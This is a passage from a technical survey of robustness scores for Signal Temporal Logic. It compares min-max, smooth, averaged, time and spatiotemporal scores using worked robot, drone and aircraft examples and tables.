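A designer who gives up some of these properties still needs the sign to be right. Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), give a simple test for this, and Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), develop it further. They keep a positive and a negative score, as AvSTL does, and leave the functions that combine them open. For "and", α combines the positive scores and β combines the sizes of the negative ones. The conditions are:

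- α(x, y) = 0 if x or y is 0,
- β(x, y) = 0 if x and y are both 0.

An "and" can then have a positive score only if both parts do, and a negative score only if at least one part does. The functions for "until" obey the same two rules. A condition's score can be positive only if its margin is positive, and negative only if its margin is negative. Both papers state the theorem that any score built this way is sound. These rules are sufficient for soundness, although the abstract of the 2026 paper calls them necessary.

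Minimum and product both qualify as α, and maximum and sum both qualify as β, so designers can mix them. One mixture, Sum-Min, uses the minimum when an "and" is satisfied and the sum of the shortfalls when it is violated. Another, which is both smooth and sound, multiplies positive scores, adds negative ones, and replaces a positive margin x with x·exp(−1/x). Two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.25, so it isn't idempotent, as the impossibility proof requires. It is also extremely flat near the boundary, where a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.0000045.

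The test exposed an error in cumulative robustness. Let x take the values 1, 3 and −5, and consider the formula "not (x ≥ 0 until x ≥ 2)". The "until" is true at the second step, so the formula is false. But the negative score of "until" adds up the failures at the other two steps, −1 and −7, so "not" gives the false formula a positive score of 8. Haghighi and colleagues already forbid "not" in front of "eventually", where the same problem occurs. Chen and colleagues instead use the min-max definition for the negative score of "until", which changes the 8 to 0.

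A sound score can still be useless for finding faults. Chen and colleagues tried a sound version that uses the minimum everywhere, but its score stayed at zero throughout the search, which found no fault on any of five benchmarks. Searches using a smoothed, unsound form of cumulative robustness also found none. Searches using min-max, the additive rules and Sum-Min needed identical numbers of simulations on four benchmarks and almost identical numbers on the fifth (352, 365 and 365). In a separate set of nine requirements with ten runs each, Sum-Min succeeded in 89 of 90 runs and min-max in 87, too small a difference to favour either. The optimiser did not use gradients, so these tests don't show whether smoothness helps.

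### Scoring the whole requirement at once

All these results concern scores computed from the scores of a formula's parts. *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification* (Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) instead translates the whole requirement into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that accepts exactly the trajectories that meet the requirement. The score is the distance from the observed trajectory to the nearest one with the opposite verdict.

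The designer chooses a semiring, a pair of operations that obey laws similar to those of addition and multiplication. One operation combines the changes needed along a path through the automaton, and the other picks the best path. With maximum and minimum, the distance is the largest single change. This is exactly the robustness degree of Fainekos and Pappas, which the min-max score can underestimate. With sum and minimum, the tropical semiring, the distance is the total change over all variables and time steps.

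As with the additive rules, the shortfalls of a violated "always" add up, but changing the weakest step is enough to break a satisfied one. For "eventually", changing the step closest to satisfying the condition is enough to fix a violation, while breaking a satisfied "eventually" requires changing every good step, so their margins add up. Sum-Min follows the same pattern but scores each part of the formula separately, so it can count a shortfall twice. If x is 6 and the requirement is "x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 5", adding the two shortfalls gives 3 + 1 = 4, although lowering x by 3 is enough. Jakšić and colleagues prove that their procedure computes the true distance if the semiring is idempotent or if the program first removes redundant conditions such as x ≤ 5.

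The paper also proves that the score's sign is correct and that any trajectory whose distance from the observed one is less than the score's magnitude has the same verdict. Because the score depends only on which trajectories meet the requirement, regrouping or repeating conditions cannot change it. Some masking remains, since a satisfied "always" still depends on its weakest step. The automaton can also be exponentially larger than the formula, so the method takes a lot of computation for long requirements.

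## Margins in time, and in space and time together

A trajectory can fail because something happens too late, and a margin in metres or volts does not measure how close it came to succeeding. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with four signals that should rise above zero at some time in a window. The first is positive for much of the window, the second has only a brief spike, and the third rises just before the window closes. All three have the same peak and therefore the same min-max score. The fourth is a slightly delayed copy of the third, and it violates the requirement. They propose time robustness, which measures shifts in time instead of margins in the signal's value.

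### Left and right time robustness

For a single condition p at time t, there are two scores:

θ⁻(p, t) = ± the time for which p has already had its current truth value

θ⁺(p, t) = ± the time for which p will keep its current truth value

The sign is plus if p is true at t and minus if it is false. The min-max rules give the scores of larger formulas, with these durations in place of the margins. Donzé and Maler call θ⁻ the left time robustness and θ⁺ the right time robustness. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) swaps these names, following the direction in which events may shift. Calling θ⁻ the "backward score" and θ⁺ the "forward score" avoids the confusion.

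Suppose a delivery robot must come within 2 metres of a drop-off point within 10 seconds. It enters this zone at 7 seconds and leaves at 12 seconds. "Eventually" takes the largest value up to the deadline, so the backward score is 3, the number of seconds the robot has been in the zone at the deadline. The forward score is 5, the number of seconds it will stay in the zone after arriving. The table compares this robot with others, none of which was in the zone earlier.

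| Time in the zone | Backward score, θ⁻ | Forward score, θ⁺ | Longest delay that still meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 12 s | 3 | 5 | 3 s |
| 9 to 12 s | 1 | 3 | 1 s |
| 2 to 3 s | 1 | 1 | 8 s |
| 2 to 12 s | 8 | 10 | 8 s |
| 12 to 15 s | −∞ | −2 | deadline missed |

Donzé and Maler guarantee that if a backward score has size s, the verdict stays the same when events happen later by less than s. A forward score gives the same guarantee for events that happen earlier. In the example, the robot has already been in the zone for 3 seconds at the 10-second mark, so if it arrives less than 3 seconds later, it is still inside at that time. Min and max extend the guarantee from the parts of the formula to the whole, as they do for margins.

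The forward score is more useful for a missed deadline. The robot that arrives at 12 seconds scores −2, one that arrives at 40 seconds scores −30, and one that never arrives scores −∞, whereas a yes-or-no answer would be "no" for all three. The forward score also works for on-off conditions such as "in fourth gear". For these, AvSTL instead uses an average that is higher the earlier the condition becomes true.

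The third row of the table shows that the backward score can understate how late a robot can be. A robot that visits from 2 to 3 seconds could be 8 seconds late and still meet the deadline, but its score is only 1. The score for "eventually" measures how much delay the condition can take at one chosen moment, and does not account for a delayed visit satisfying the condition at a later moment. The guarantee still holds, but an optimiser that maximises this score will make the robot wait in the zone until the deadline, whether or not waiting is useful.

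### Masking in time, and no credit for depth

The score still uses min and max, so a single crossing time determines it. Suppose the robot that delivers from 7 to 12 seconds must also return to its charger within 30 seconds, and it arrives at 22 seconds and stays. The charging requirement has a backward score of 8 and the delivery has a score of 3, so the "and" of the two has a score of 3. Returning at 15 seconds would not change this. Likewise, if the delivery is 2 seconds late and the return is 20 seconds late, the forward score is −20, and delivering on time would not improve it.

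For a violated "always", the forward score is minus the length of the longest violation that begins in the window. The speeding car from the earlier example, with one second at 30 over the limit and then a minute at 10 over, has a forward score of −61. Removing the minute at 10 over raises the forward score to −1 but leaves the min-max score at −30. Cutting the peak from 30 over to 10 over instead raises the min-max score to −10 but leaves the forward score at −61. If the car in the original example also speeds for 50 seconds later on, at no more than 30 over, neither score changes.

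Time robustness doesn't depend on the size of the spatial margin. If two robots wait in the zone from 2 to 12 seconds, one a centimetre inside its edge and the other at the drop-off point, both get a backward score of 8. A position error of two centimetres could put the first robot outside the zone for the whole visit.

Small errors can also change the score abruptly. If noise puts the robot that arrives at 7 seconds outside the zone for an instant at 8.5 seconds, its longest stretch in the zone by the deadline falls from 3 seconds to 1.5, no matter how far outside it goes. Such jumps occur whenever a condition changes its truth value, and Donzé and Maler describe them as unavoidable.

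### Time robustness at a chosen margin

In Donzé and Maler's combined score, the user chooses a space margin c, and a condition counts as true only while its margin f(x(t)) is at least c. The score is the time robustness of the formula with these stricter conditions, written θ⁻_c for the backward version and θ⁺_c for the forward one. On a graph of a single condition's margin, the two scores give the base of the largest rectangle of height c that fits under the curve around time t.

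Suppose the delivery robot moves along a straight corridor at 0.4 metres per second. It is 2 metres from the drop-off point at 7 seconds and 0.8 metres away at 10 seconds. It then turns round and drives away at 0.6 metres per second, leaving the zone at 12 seconds.

| Required margin c | Robot has this margin from | Backward score at margin c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 7 s | 3 s |
| 0.4 m | 8 s | 2 s |
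| 0.8 m | 9 s | 1 s |
| 1.2 m | 10 s | 0 s |

The first row is plain time robustness, and the 1.2 in the last row is the min-max score. Each row in between gives a joint guarantee. At c = 0.4, the robot can be late by anything under 2 seconds and also be off its planned position by anything under 0.4 metres.

The choice of c can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a cautious robot gets 0.2 metres inside the zone at 2 seconds and waits there until 12 seconds. At c = 0.2, its backward score is 8, compared with 2.5 for the robot that arrives at 7 seconds. At c = 0.4, the cautious robot fails and the other scores 2. The user therefore has to decide how large a position error matters before comparing the two trajectories.

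The same c applies to every condition, so a formula that mixes metres with revolutions per minute needs normalising first. Formulas containing "not" can also give the wrong result. If p has a margin between 0 and c, the stricter version of p is false, so "not p" counts as true although p holds. An engineer can avoid this by rewriting the formula without "not", for example by replacing "not x ≥ 5" with a condition on 5 − x.

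Donzé and Maler point out that the user can also do the reverse, fixing the time shifts and asking for the largest space margin. They describe the achievable combinations as "a kind of Pareto curve", meaning a set of trade-offs in which one quantity can improve only if another gets worse.

### Synchronous and asynchronous shifts

Rodionova and colleagues define two scores for time shifts. Synchronous temporal robustness covers shifts that move all conditions by the same amount. To compute it, a program evaluates the whole formula at every starting time and counts how long the current verdict lasts. Asynchronous temporal robustness allows each condition its own shift. It is a slightly modified version of Donzé and Maler's score, so it applies min and max to the durations of the individual conditions.

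Suppose two drones must be over the same field at the same time at some point in the first 10 seconds. Drone A is there from 4 to 8 seconds and drone B from 5 to 9, so they overlap from 5 to 8. If both are late by the same amount, they still meet in time as long as the delay is at most 5 seconds, so the synchronous backward score is 5. The asynchronous backward score is 3, because at 8 seconds drone A has been over the field for 4 seconds and drone B for 3.

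| Change | Drone A over the field | Drone B over the field | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 8 s | 5 to 9 s | yes |
| Both 4 s late | 8 to 12 s | 9 to 13 s | yes |
| Only B 4 s late | 4 to 8 s | 9 to 13 s | no |
| A 2 s early, B 2 s late | 2 to 6 s | 7 to 11 s | no |

The synchronous score gives no protection when only drone B is late. The asynchronous score is also limited, because its backward and forward values, both 3 in the last row, each cover shifts in only one direction. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) also states two separate guarantees, one for conditions that shift earlier and one for conditions that shift later. Neither guarantee covers one drone being early while the other is late.

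Rodionova and colleagues prove that both scores are sound, although a score of zero does not determine whether the formula is satisfied. They also prove that the asynchronous score is never larger in magnitude than the synchronous one. The two are equal for a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always", and for a violated formula that uses only "or" and "eventually", provided "not" applies only to single conditions.

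With discrete time steps, a synchronous score of r means that the verdict stays the same under every shift of up to r steps and changes at r + 1. The asynchronous score is less precise because it is only a lower limit. For the robot that visits the drop-off zone from 2 to 3 seconds, the asynchronous backward score is 1 and the synchronous one is 8, although there is only one condition to shift.

Shifting a condition in time can also differ from delaying a machine. Rodionova and colleagues give an example of three drones, each with an altitude and a velocity. The asynchronous guarantee applies to the drones' own delays if every condition concerns a single drone and a delay affects that drone's altitude and velocity equally. It doesn't cover a condition on the distance between two drones. When one drone is late, the pair passes through combinations of positions that never occurred in the original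 trajectory, so shifting the original distance signal can't reproduce the new one.

### Planning for the largest tolerable delay

With discrete time steps, time robustness is a whole number of steps. Small changes to the control inputs usually leave it unchanged, so it gives a gradient search no direction. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) therefore uses a mixed-integer linear program instead. The 2022 paper extends this approach to both kinds of shift. The method needs a fixed planning horizon, and the system dynamics and conditions must be expressible in such a program, as linear ones are. The solver maximises the chosen score, subject to a positive lower bound that ensures the plan meets the requirement.

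The main step is to count, with linear constraints, how long the verdict stays the same. For the synchronous forward score, a binary variable records the verdict on the whole formula at each starting step. One counter moves backwards from the end of the horizon, going up by one at each step where the verdict is "true" and returning to zero where it is "false". A second counter does the same for "false" but counts downwards. The program then subtracts one from the length of the current run of equal verdicts, because a verdict that holds only at the current step tolerates no shift.

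In one of the paper's examples, the formula is true at the first two of ten steps, false at the next six and true at the last two. The scores are 1, 0, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 0. A score of zero is inconclusive because the second and eighth steps both score zero, though the formula is true at the second and false at the eighth.

The number of yes-or-no variables in the synchronous program is proportional to the number of time steps times the number of conditions. The asynchronous program must run the counters for every condition and add constraints for each min and max, so it is slower to solve. Rodionova and colleagues leave the choice between the two scores to the designer. The synchronous score is reasonable if one clock or one late start delays the whole system, but a team of robots with independent delays needs the asynchronous score.

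*Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (2023) presents a faster way to plan trajectories that must still meet the requirement when their parts shift in time by different amounts. A naive method would list every combination of shifts, and the list grows exponentially with the number of parts. The paper's encoding avoids this list, which made planning more than ten times faster than the naive method in its case studies. The paper also shows that its algorithms are sound and complete.

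### Spatiotemporal robustness as a set of trade-offs

Reporting the space score and the time score side by side does not show how much of both disturbances a system can tolerate together, because each score measures tolerance to one disturbance when the other is absent. The delivery robot in the corridor would score 1.2 metres and 3 seconds, but it cannot tolerate both at once. After a delay of 2 seconds, it is still 1.6 metres from the drop-off point at the deadline, so a position error of more than 0.4 metres breaks the requirement.

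*Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) replaces the pair with a set of disturbance levels. A level (Δx, Δt) allows each component of the trajectory, such as a coordinate of one vehicle, to shift in time by its own amount of up to Δt steps in either direction, and then allows an error of size up to Δx at every step. A level is admissible if the requirement still holds under every disturbance it allows.

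One level exceeds another if at least one of its two numbers is larger and neither is smaller. This order is only partial. For example, (0.8 metres, 1 second) exceeds (0.4 metres, 1 second), but neither (0.8 metres, 1 second) nor (0.4 metres, 2 seconds) exceeds the other. The spatiotemporal robustness of a trajectory is the set of admissible levels that no other admissible level exceeds. If time advances in one-second steps, the delivery robot's set is (1.2, 0), (0.8, 1), (0.4, 2) and (0, 3).

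The definition is sound: a trajectory with a non-empty set meets the requirement, because every admissible level includes the case of no disturbance. A trajectory that breaks the requirement therefore has an empty set, however narrowly it fails. Min-max and time robustness are negative for such trajectories and show how far they are from success, but an empty set gives a search no value to improve.

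### Computing the set

Testing every disturbed trajectory is impractical, so Schön and Lindemann compute the exact set only for single conditions and combine the sets through the formula. For "and" and "always", they keep the levels that are admissible for every part, and for "or" and "eventually", the levels that are admissible for at least one part on its own. They prove that every level in the result is admissible, so the method can understate the robustness but not overstate it.

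The delivery robot shows how much this can lose:

| Time shift, up to | Largest position error, exact | Largest position error, computed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 1 s | 0.8 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 s | 0.4 m | 0 m |
| 3 s | 0 m | none |

For a shift of one second, the computation requires a single moment at which the robot is in the zone whether it is early or late. The best moment is at 10 seconds, when the robot is 1.2 metres from the drop-off point if it is late and 1.4 metres away if it is early and already leaving. The larger distance allows an error of 0.6 metres. In reality, an early robot would satisfy "eventually" at 9 seconds, so only the late case matters.

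"Or" loses information for the same reason, since a trajectory may satisfy it through one alternative under some disturbances and through the other under the rest. The published proof includes the claim that a level is admissible for an "or" exactly when it is admissible for at least one of its parts. This is false in the earlier example with two overlapping ranges, where the "or" tolerates an error of 2 but each range alone tolerates only 1. The theorem needs only the weaker, true claim that every level admissible for either part is also admissible for the "or".

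For a single condition, the algorithm increases the time shift one step at a time:

1. With no time shift, find the largest error that the condition can tolerate.
2. Increase the permitted shift by one step, and test only the combinations of shifts that this adds.
3. Keep the smallest tolerable error found so far, and stop when a shift breaks the condition without any error.

In general, each test is an optimisation problem. It becomes a simple evaluation if the margin is a signed distance to a region, because moving a point by Δx can change its distance by at most Δx. The number of combinations of shifts still grows exponentially with the number of components. Three coordinates, each shifted by up to 50 steps in either direction, give 101³ combinations, about a million, at each moment the formula refers to.

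### A fighter jet and a pedestrian

Schön and Lindemann scored a simulated F-16 flight of 1,848 time steps. The jet had to avoid a no-fly zone, stay clear of a threat corridor from step 581 onwards, and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 feet between steps 1,349 and 1,649. For time shifts below 30 steps, the climb requirement determined how large an error the flight could tolerate. For shifts of 30 steps or more, the corridor requirement did, because a long enough delay left the jet in the corridor past step 581.

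A min-max score corresponds to the point on the curve with no time shift, so it would show the climb as the weakest part and not reveal the problem with the corridor. But masking still occurs at each point on the curve. The no-fly zone never determined the result, so flying further from it would not have changed the curve.

The computation took 53.23 seconds for the no-fly zone, 2.91 seconds for the corridor and 13.62 seconds for the climb. The no-fly zone computation covered only the steps from 1,500 onwards. Combining the results took 0.0001 seconds. The total of about 70 seconds is acceptable for studying one flight, but in a falsification search with 1,000 simulations, scoring alone would take more than 19 hours at that speed.

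The other test used a recording from the Waymo Open Dataset in which a vehicle passes a crossing moments before a pedestrian steps into the road. The requirement was that they stay at least 1 metre apart for all 91 time steps. This condition depends on the positions of both the vehicle and the pedestrian, each of which may be early or late, so Rodionova and colleagues' result for separate drones does not cover it. The tolerable position error fell almost linearly as the permitted time shift grew, but the slope was not proportional to the relative speed of the vehicle and the pedestrian, although one might expect it to be. With the pedestrian fixed on the pavement, the curve was no longer linear. The two computations took 0.67 and 0.03 seconds.

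Donzé and Maler's 2010 score gives a number for each c and traces a trade-off curve as c varies. Schön and Lindemann understate this when they say that earlier work on combined robustness, including Donzé and Maler's, provides only a single number. Their 2026 paper adds independent shifts in both directions, proofs for joint disturbances and a way to compute the whole curve.

### Metres against seconds

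A set of trade-offs describes a trajectory more fully than one number, but an optimiser has to rank trajectories. The cautious robot, which waits 0.2 metres inside the zone, tolerates longer delays if position errors stay below 0.2 metres. Only the robot that arrives at 7 seconds tolerates larger errors. Their trade-off curves therefore cross, so maximising the set doesn't determine which robot is better.

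Turning each set into one number requires a rate for converting seconds into metres. Suppose a designer multiplies the tolerable delay in seconds by a rate λ, adds the tolerable error in metres, and takes the largest total for each robot. At low rates, the robot that arrives at 7 seconds scores 1.2 and the cautious robot 0.2 + 8λ. The cautious robot scores higher once a second of delay counts for more than 0.125 metres of error. Neither the logic nor the trajectory determines this rate. A score that mixes depth with timing, as AvSTL does, has such a rate built into its formula, even though the designer never states it.

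A designer who knows one of the disturbances can avoid setting a rate. If the position sensor is accurate to 0.3 metres, the designer can set c to 0.3 and maximise the time robustness at that margin. For linear conditions, Rodionova and colleagues' program can do this without modification. If the designer instead knows the longest possible delay, they can fix the delay and maximise the space margin. Schön and Lindemann leave the use of their sets in control to future work, but their method for tracing the curve also fixes one disturbance and maximises the other.

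Fixing one quantity restores a score that a solver can maximise, and with it the masking of min and max.

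## The same trajectories under each score

The sections above tested each score on its own examples, so their numbers are hard to compare. This section applies the scores to the same eleven runs. Each run has five time steps and a single condition whose margin lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement covers all five steps. The condition's score at each step is its margin, so the AGM values omit the division by two that Mehdipour and colleagues apply to each condition.

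### Six runs that must always keep clear

Suppose the margin is a robot's clearance from an obstacle and the requirement is "always keep clear".

| Run | Clearance margins | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 at every step | yes |
| A2 | 0.1, then 0.8 four times | yes |
| A3 | 0.3 at every step | yes |
| A4 | −0.1, then 0.8 four times | no |
| A5 | −0.1 at every step | no |
| A6 | −0.5, then 0.8 four times | no |

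Log-sum-exp uses a sharpness of β = 10, the generalised mean uses p = 1 and a negligible smoothing constant, the new operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas uses ν = 1, and the additive rules use a time step of 1. Time robustness is the number of consecutive steps, counting forward and including the current one, for which the condition keeps its truth value, with a minus sign if the condition is false. The count stops at the end of the run.

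| Score | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Log-sum-exp | −0.061 | 0.100 | 0.139 | −0.100 | −0.261 | −0.500 |
| Plain mean | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.1 | 0.54 |
| AGM | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.3 | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Generalised mean | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.3 | −0.045 | −0.1 | −0.22 |
| New operator | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.3 | −0.100 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
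| Additive rules | 0.02 | 0.067 | 0.06 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Time robustness | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 | −1 |

One worked value for each rule shows where the numbers come from:

| Rule | Run | Arithmetic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | A2 | min(0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.1 |
| Log-sum-exp | A1 | 0.1 − ln(5)/10 | −0.061 |
| Plain mean | A4 | (−0.1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 | 0.62 |
| AGM, requirement met | A2 | (1.1 × 1.8⁴)^(1/5) − 1 | 0.63 |
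| AGM, requirement violated | A6 | −0.5/5 | −0.1 |
| Generalised mean, met | A2 | (0.1 × 0.8⁴)^(1/5) | 0.53 |
| Generalised mean, violated | A6 | −√(0.5²/5) | −0.22 |
| New operator, met | A2 | (0.1 + 4 × 0.8e^(−7)) / (1 + 4e^(−7)) | 0.103 |
| New operator, violated | A6 | −0.5 × (1 + 4e^(−5.2)) / (1 + 4e^(−2.6)) | −0.39 |
| Additive rules, met | A2 | 1/(1/0.1 + 4/0.8) | 0.067 |
| Additive rules, violated | A5 | −(5 × 0.1) | −0.5 |
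| Time robustness | A5 | min(−5, −4, −3, −2, −1) | −5 |

In the new operator's value for A6, 2.6 is the gap between 0.8 and −0.5, divided by 0.5. The 5.2 is twice that because the gap reduces both the weight of a safe step and the value the operator assigns to that step.

### A narrow moment against a steady margin

A3 is a safer run than A2. A disturbance that reduces the clearance by 0.2 at the first step makes the robot hit the obstacle in A2 but not in A3. Min-max, log-sum-exp and the new operator all score A3 higher. The plain mean, the generalised mean, the additive rules and AGM all score A2 higher, and AGM gives A2 more than twice the score of A3.

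The scores differ in how narrow the first step of A2 would have to be before A3 came out ahead:

| Score | A3 scores higher once A2's first margin is below |
|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.3 |
| New operator | 0.20 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.14 |
| Additive rules | 0.086 |
| Generalised mean | 0.006 |
| AGM | 0 (only once the run violates the requirement) |
| Plain mean | never |

The additive rules therefore rank A2 higher only because its dip is fairly mild. With AGM, a learner can let the first margin shrink almost to zero and still score 0.60, twice the score of the steady run. If that margin reaches zero, the score drops to 0, although *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues, 2021) lists AGM as weakly smooth, a property that includes continuity.

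Min-max has the opposite weakness, because it gives A1 and A2 the same score even though A2 has more clearance. An engineer who wants to keep the guarantee of the minimum and still reward that clearance could rank runs by their minimum and use the plain mean only to break ties. The order would then be A3, A2, A1, A4, A5, A6.

A strict order of this kind is very sensitive to small differences in the minimum, since 0.101 beats 0.1 whatever happens at the other steps. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* when they ranked a car's requirements by priority. A plan with costs of 3.005 and 100 beats one with costs of 3.006 and 2, because the first cost decides. They group the costs into intervals and treat those in the same interval as equal. The same remedy would work for minimum margins, though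 it would give up a little guaranteed clearance within each interval.

### Deep violations against long ones

The plain mean gives the violating runs A4 and A6 scores of 0.62 and 0.54, while the safe run A3 scores only 0.3. The constraints that Lindemann and Dimarogonas add to their controller would exclude both violating runs, but the controller would then select A2, the run with the dip.

The robot in A5 is slightly inside the obstacle for the whole run, while the robot in A6 goes deep inside for one step and then stays well clear. The shortfalls add up to 0.5 in both runs, so AGM and the additive rules each give the two runs the same score. Min-max, log-sum-exp, the generalised mean and the new operator all give A6 the lower score. Time robustness gives A5 the lower score, −5 compared with −1 for A6.

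The right ranking depends on the condition. For a collision, depth matters most, and a learner that treats the two runs as equal may accept a hard impact in exchange for fewer light contacts. For driving outside a lane, duration may matter more. Halder and colleagues give the example of a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two of its possible paths go equally far over the line, so they get the same min-max score for staying in the lane, even though only one of them returns to it.

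Their remedy, space-left-time robustness, keeps min and max and changes only the score of a single condition. The score covers the unbroken stretch, starting at the current step, in which the condition keeps its truth value. At each step of this stretch, it adds the size of the margin to w times the elapsed share of the planning horizon. The score is the largest of these sums, with a minus sign if the condition is false. A5 then scores −(0.1 + w) and A6 scores −0.5, so the two runs tie at w = 0.4. With a smaller w, A6's deep violation is worse, and with a larger w, A5's long one is. AGM and the additive rules also trade depth against duration, but their formulas fix the rate.

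The score suits violations better than successes. It gives A2 a value of 0.8 for any w, because the wide margins after the first step count toward that step's score. This does no harm in Halder and colleagues' planner, which converts only negative scores into costs.

They also object to averaging across the parts of a requirement. Under a power mean, a part that fails by 100 and one that holds by 0.1 combine to −50, which understates the failure and hides which part caused it. AGM's rule for a violated "and" also gives −50 when applied to unnormalised margins. Min-max gives −100 but does not show the second part.

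Min-max gives A4 and A5 the same score because they fail by the same amount, although A4 fails for one step and A5 for five. The new operator scores them almost the same, at −0.09995 for A4 and −0.1 for A5. AGM's score for A4 is only a fifth as far below zero as its score for A5, so a learner that removes four of the five violations gets a clearly better score.

### Five runs that must eventually reach a goal

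Now suppose the margin is positive inside a goal region and the requirement is "eventually reach the goal".

| Run | Goal margins | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.6, then −0.2 four times | yes |
| E2 | −0.2 four times, then 0.6 | yes |
| E3 | −0.2 twice, then 0.3 three times | yes |
| E4 | −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 | no |
| E5 | −0.1, then −0.8 four times | no |

The plain-mean score keeps the maximum for "eventually", so it gives the same values as min-max. For the Gilpin measure, the sharpness is 10.

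| Score | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.410 | −0.065 | −0.100 |
| Gilpin measure | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.298 | −0.139 | −0.103 |
| Generalised mean | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.33 | −0.53 |
| New operator | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.139 | −0.103 |
| Cumulative, positive score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| AGM | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.40 | −0.63 |
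| Additive rules | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.049 | −0.067 |
| Averaged "eventually", positive score | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged "eventually", negative score | 0 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.42 | −0.1 |
| Time robustness | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

For E3, the cumulative score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and AGM divides this by the five steps to get 0.18. For E4, AGM gives 1 − (1.8 × 1.6 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1)^(1/5), about −0.40. Averaged "eventually", here a discrete version of Akazaki and Hasuo's definition, is the mean over all steps of the best value so far. For E2 these values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.12.

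E1 and E2 contain the same margins in a different order. The robot in E1 starts in the goal region and leaves, while the robot in E2 arrives at the last step. Only averaged "eventually" distinguishes them, with a positive score of 0.6 for the early visit and 0.12 for the late one. Cumulative robustness and AGM each score E1 and E2 equally, although Haghighi and colleagues describe cumulative robustness as rewarding signals that reach the condition faster.

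In E3 the robot arrives late and goes less deep, but stays for three steps. Cumulative robustness, AGM, the additive rules and time robustness all rank it first. Min-max, the two smooth scores, the generalised mean and the new operator rank it below both brief visits. Averaged "eventually" ranks it between the two.

If the robot in E1 kept its margin of 0.6 for all five steps, the averaged score would remain 0.6. The cumulative score would rise from 0.6 to 3 and the AGM score from 0.12 to 0.6.

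Averaged "always" gives the first set of runs the same scores as min-max, because all their dips come at step one. If the dip in A2 came at the last step, its positive score would be 0.66 instead of 0.1.

### Two ways to miss the goal

E4 and E5 both come within 0.1 of the goal. The robot in E4 approaches steadily and runs out of time, whereas the robot in E5 starts close and moves away. Min-max gives both −0.1. A designer could reasonably rank either one higher, because E4 might succeed with one more step and E5 needs only a small correction at the start.

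AGM ranks E4 above E5 because E4's margins are less negative on average. Averaged "eventually" ranks E5 higher, with a negative score of −0.1 against −0.42 for E4, because E5's near miss comes first. A search guided by this score favors trajectories that are near the goal early, even if the robot then drives away from it.

Log-sum-exp and the Gilpin measure rank these runs differently, although both approximate the same maximum at the same sharpness. In E4 the second-best margin, −0.2, is close to the best. Log-sum-exp increases when other margins are near the maximum, so it gives E4 the higher score. The Gilpin measure is a weighted average, so the second-best margin pulls the score of E4 down to −0.139. The exact score does not rank the runs, so their order depends on the smoothing formula.

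The positive cumulative score is 0 for both E4 and E5. The negative cumulative score separates them, with −2.1 for E4 and −3.3 for E5, but it is also negative for E1 (−0.8), even though E1 reaches the goal.

Dhonthi and colleagues tested several of these scores on a requirement with three "eventually" parts. A simulated robot arm had to visit one region between 3 and 4 seconds, another between 8 and 10 seconds, and a third between 13 and 15 seconds. The search adjusted nine parameters of the motion over about 60 trials. The table shows the share of trials that met the whole requirement. Bayesian optimisation chooses each trial using a statistical model of the earlier ones, and CMA-ES is an evolutionary search.

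| Score | Bayesian optimisation | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Log-sum-exp | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Gilpin measure | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| AGM | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| New operator | 27.4% | 6.7% |

With Bayesian optimisation, the Gilpin measure and the new operator had more than twice the success rate of min-max. Both rank a brief, deep visit above a longer, shallower one, so rewarding longer visits does not explain the gain. The CMA-ES column is weak evidence because its percentages correspond to only one to four successful trials. Dhonthi and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated each search, and they note that the smooth scores need tuning for each problem.

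### How to count time steps

On short runs, time robustness scores depend on whether the current step is counted. The count used here includes it, so a condition scores 1 if it holds for one step and −1 if it fails for one step. Halder and colleagues leave the current step out. A violation that lasts a single step then scores −1 × 0 = 0, so A4 and A6 score 0. The safe runs A1 to A3 also score 0, because no steps remain to count at the end of the run.

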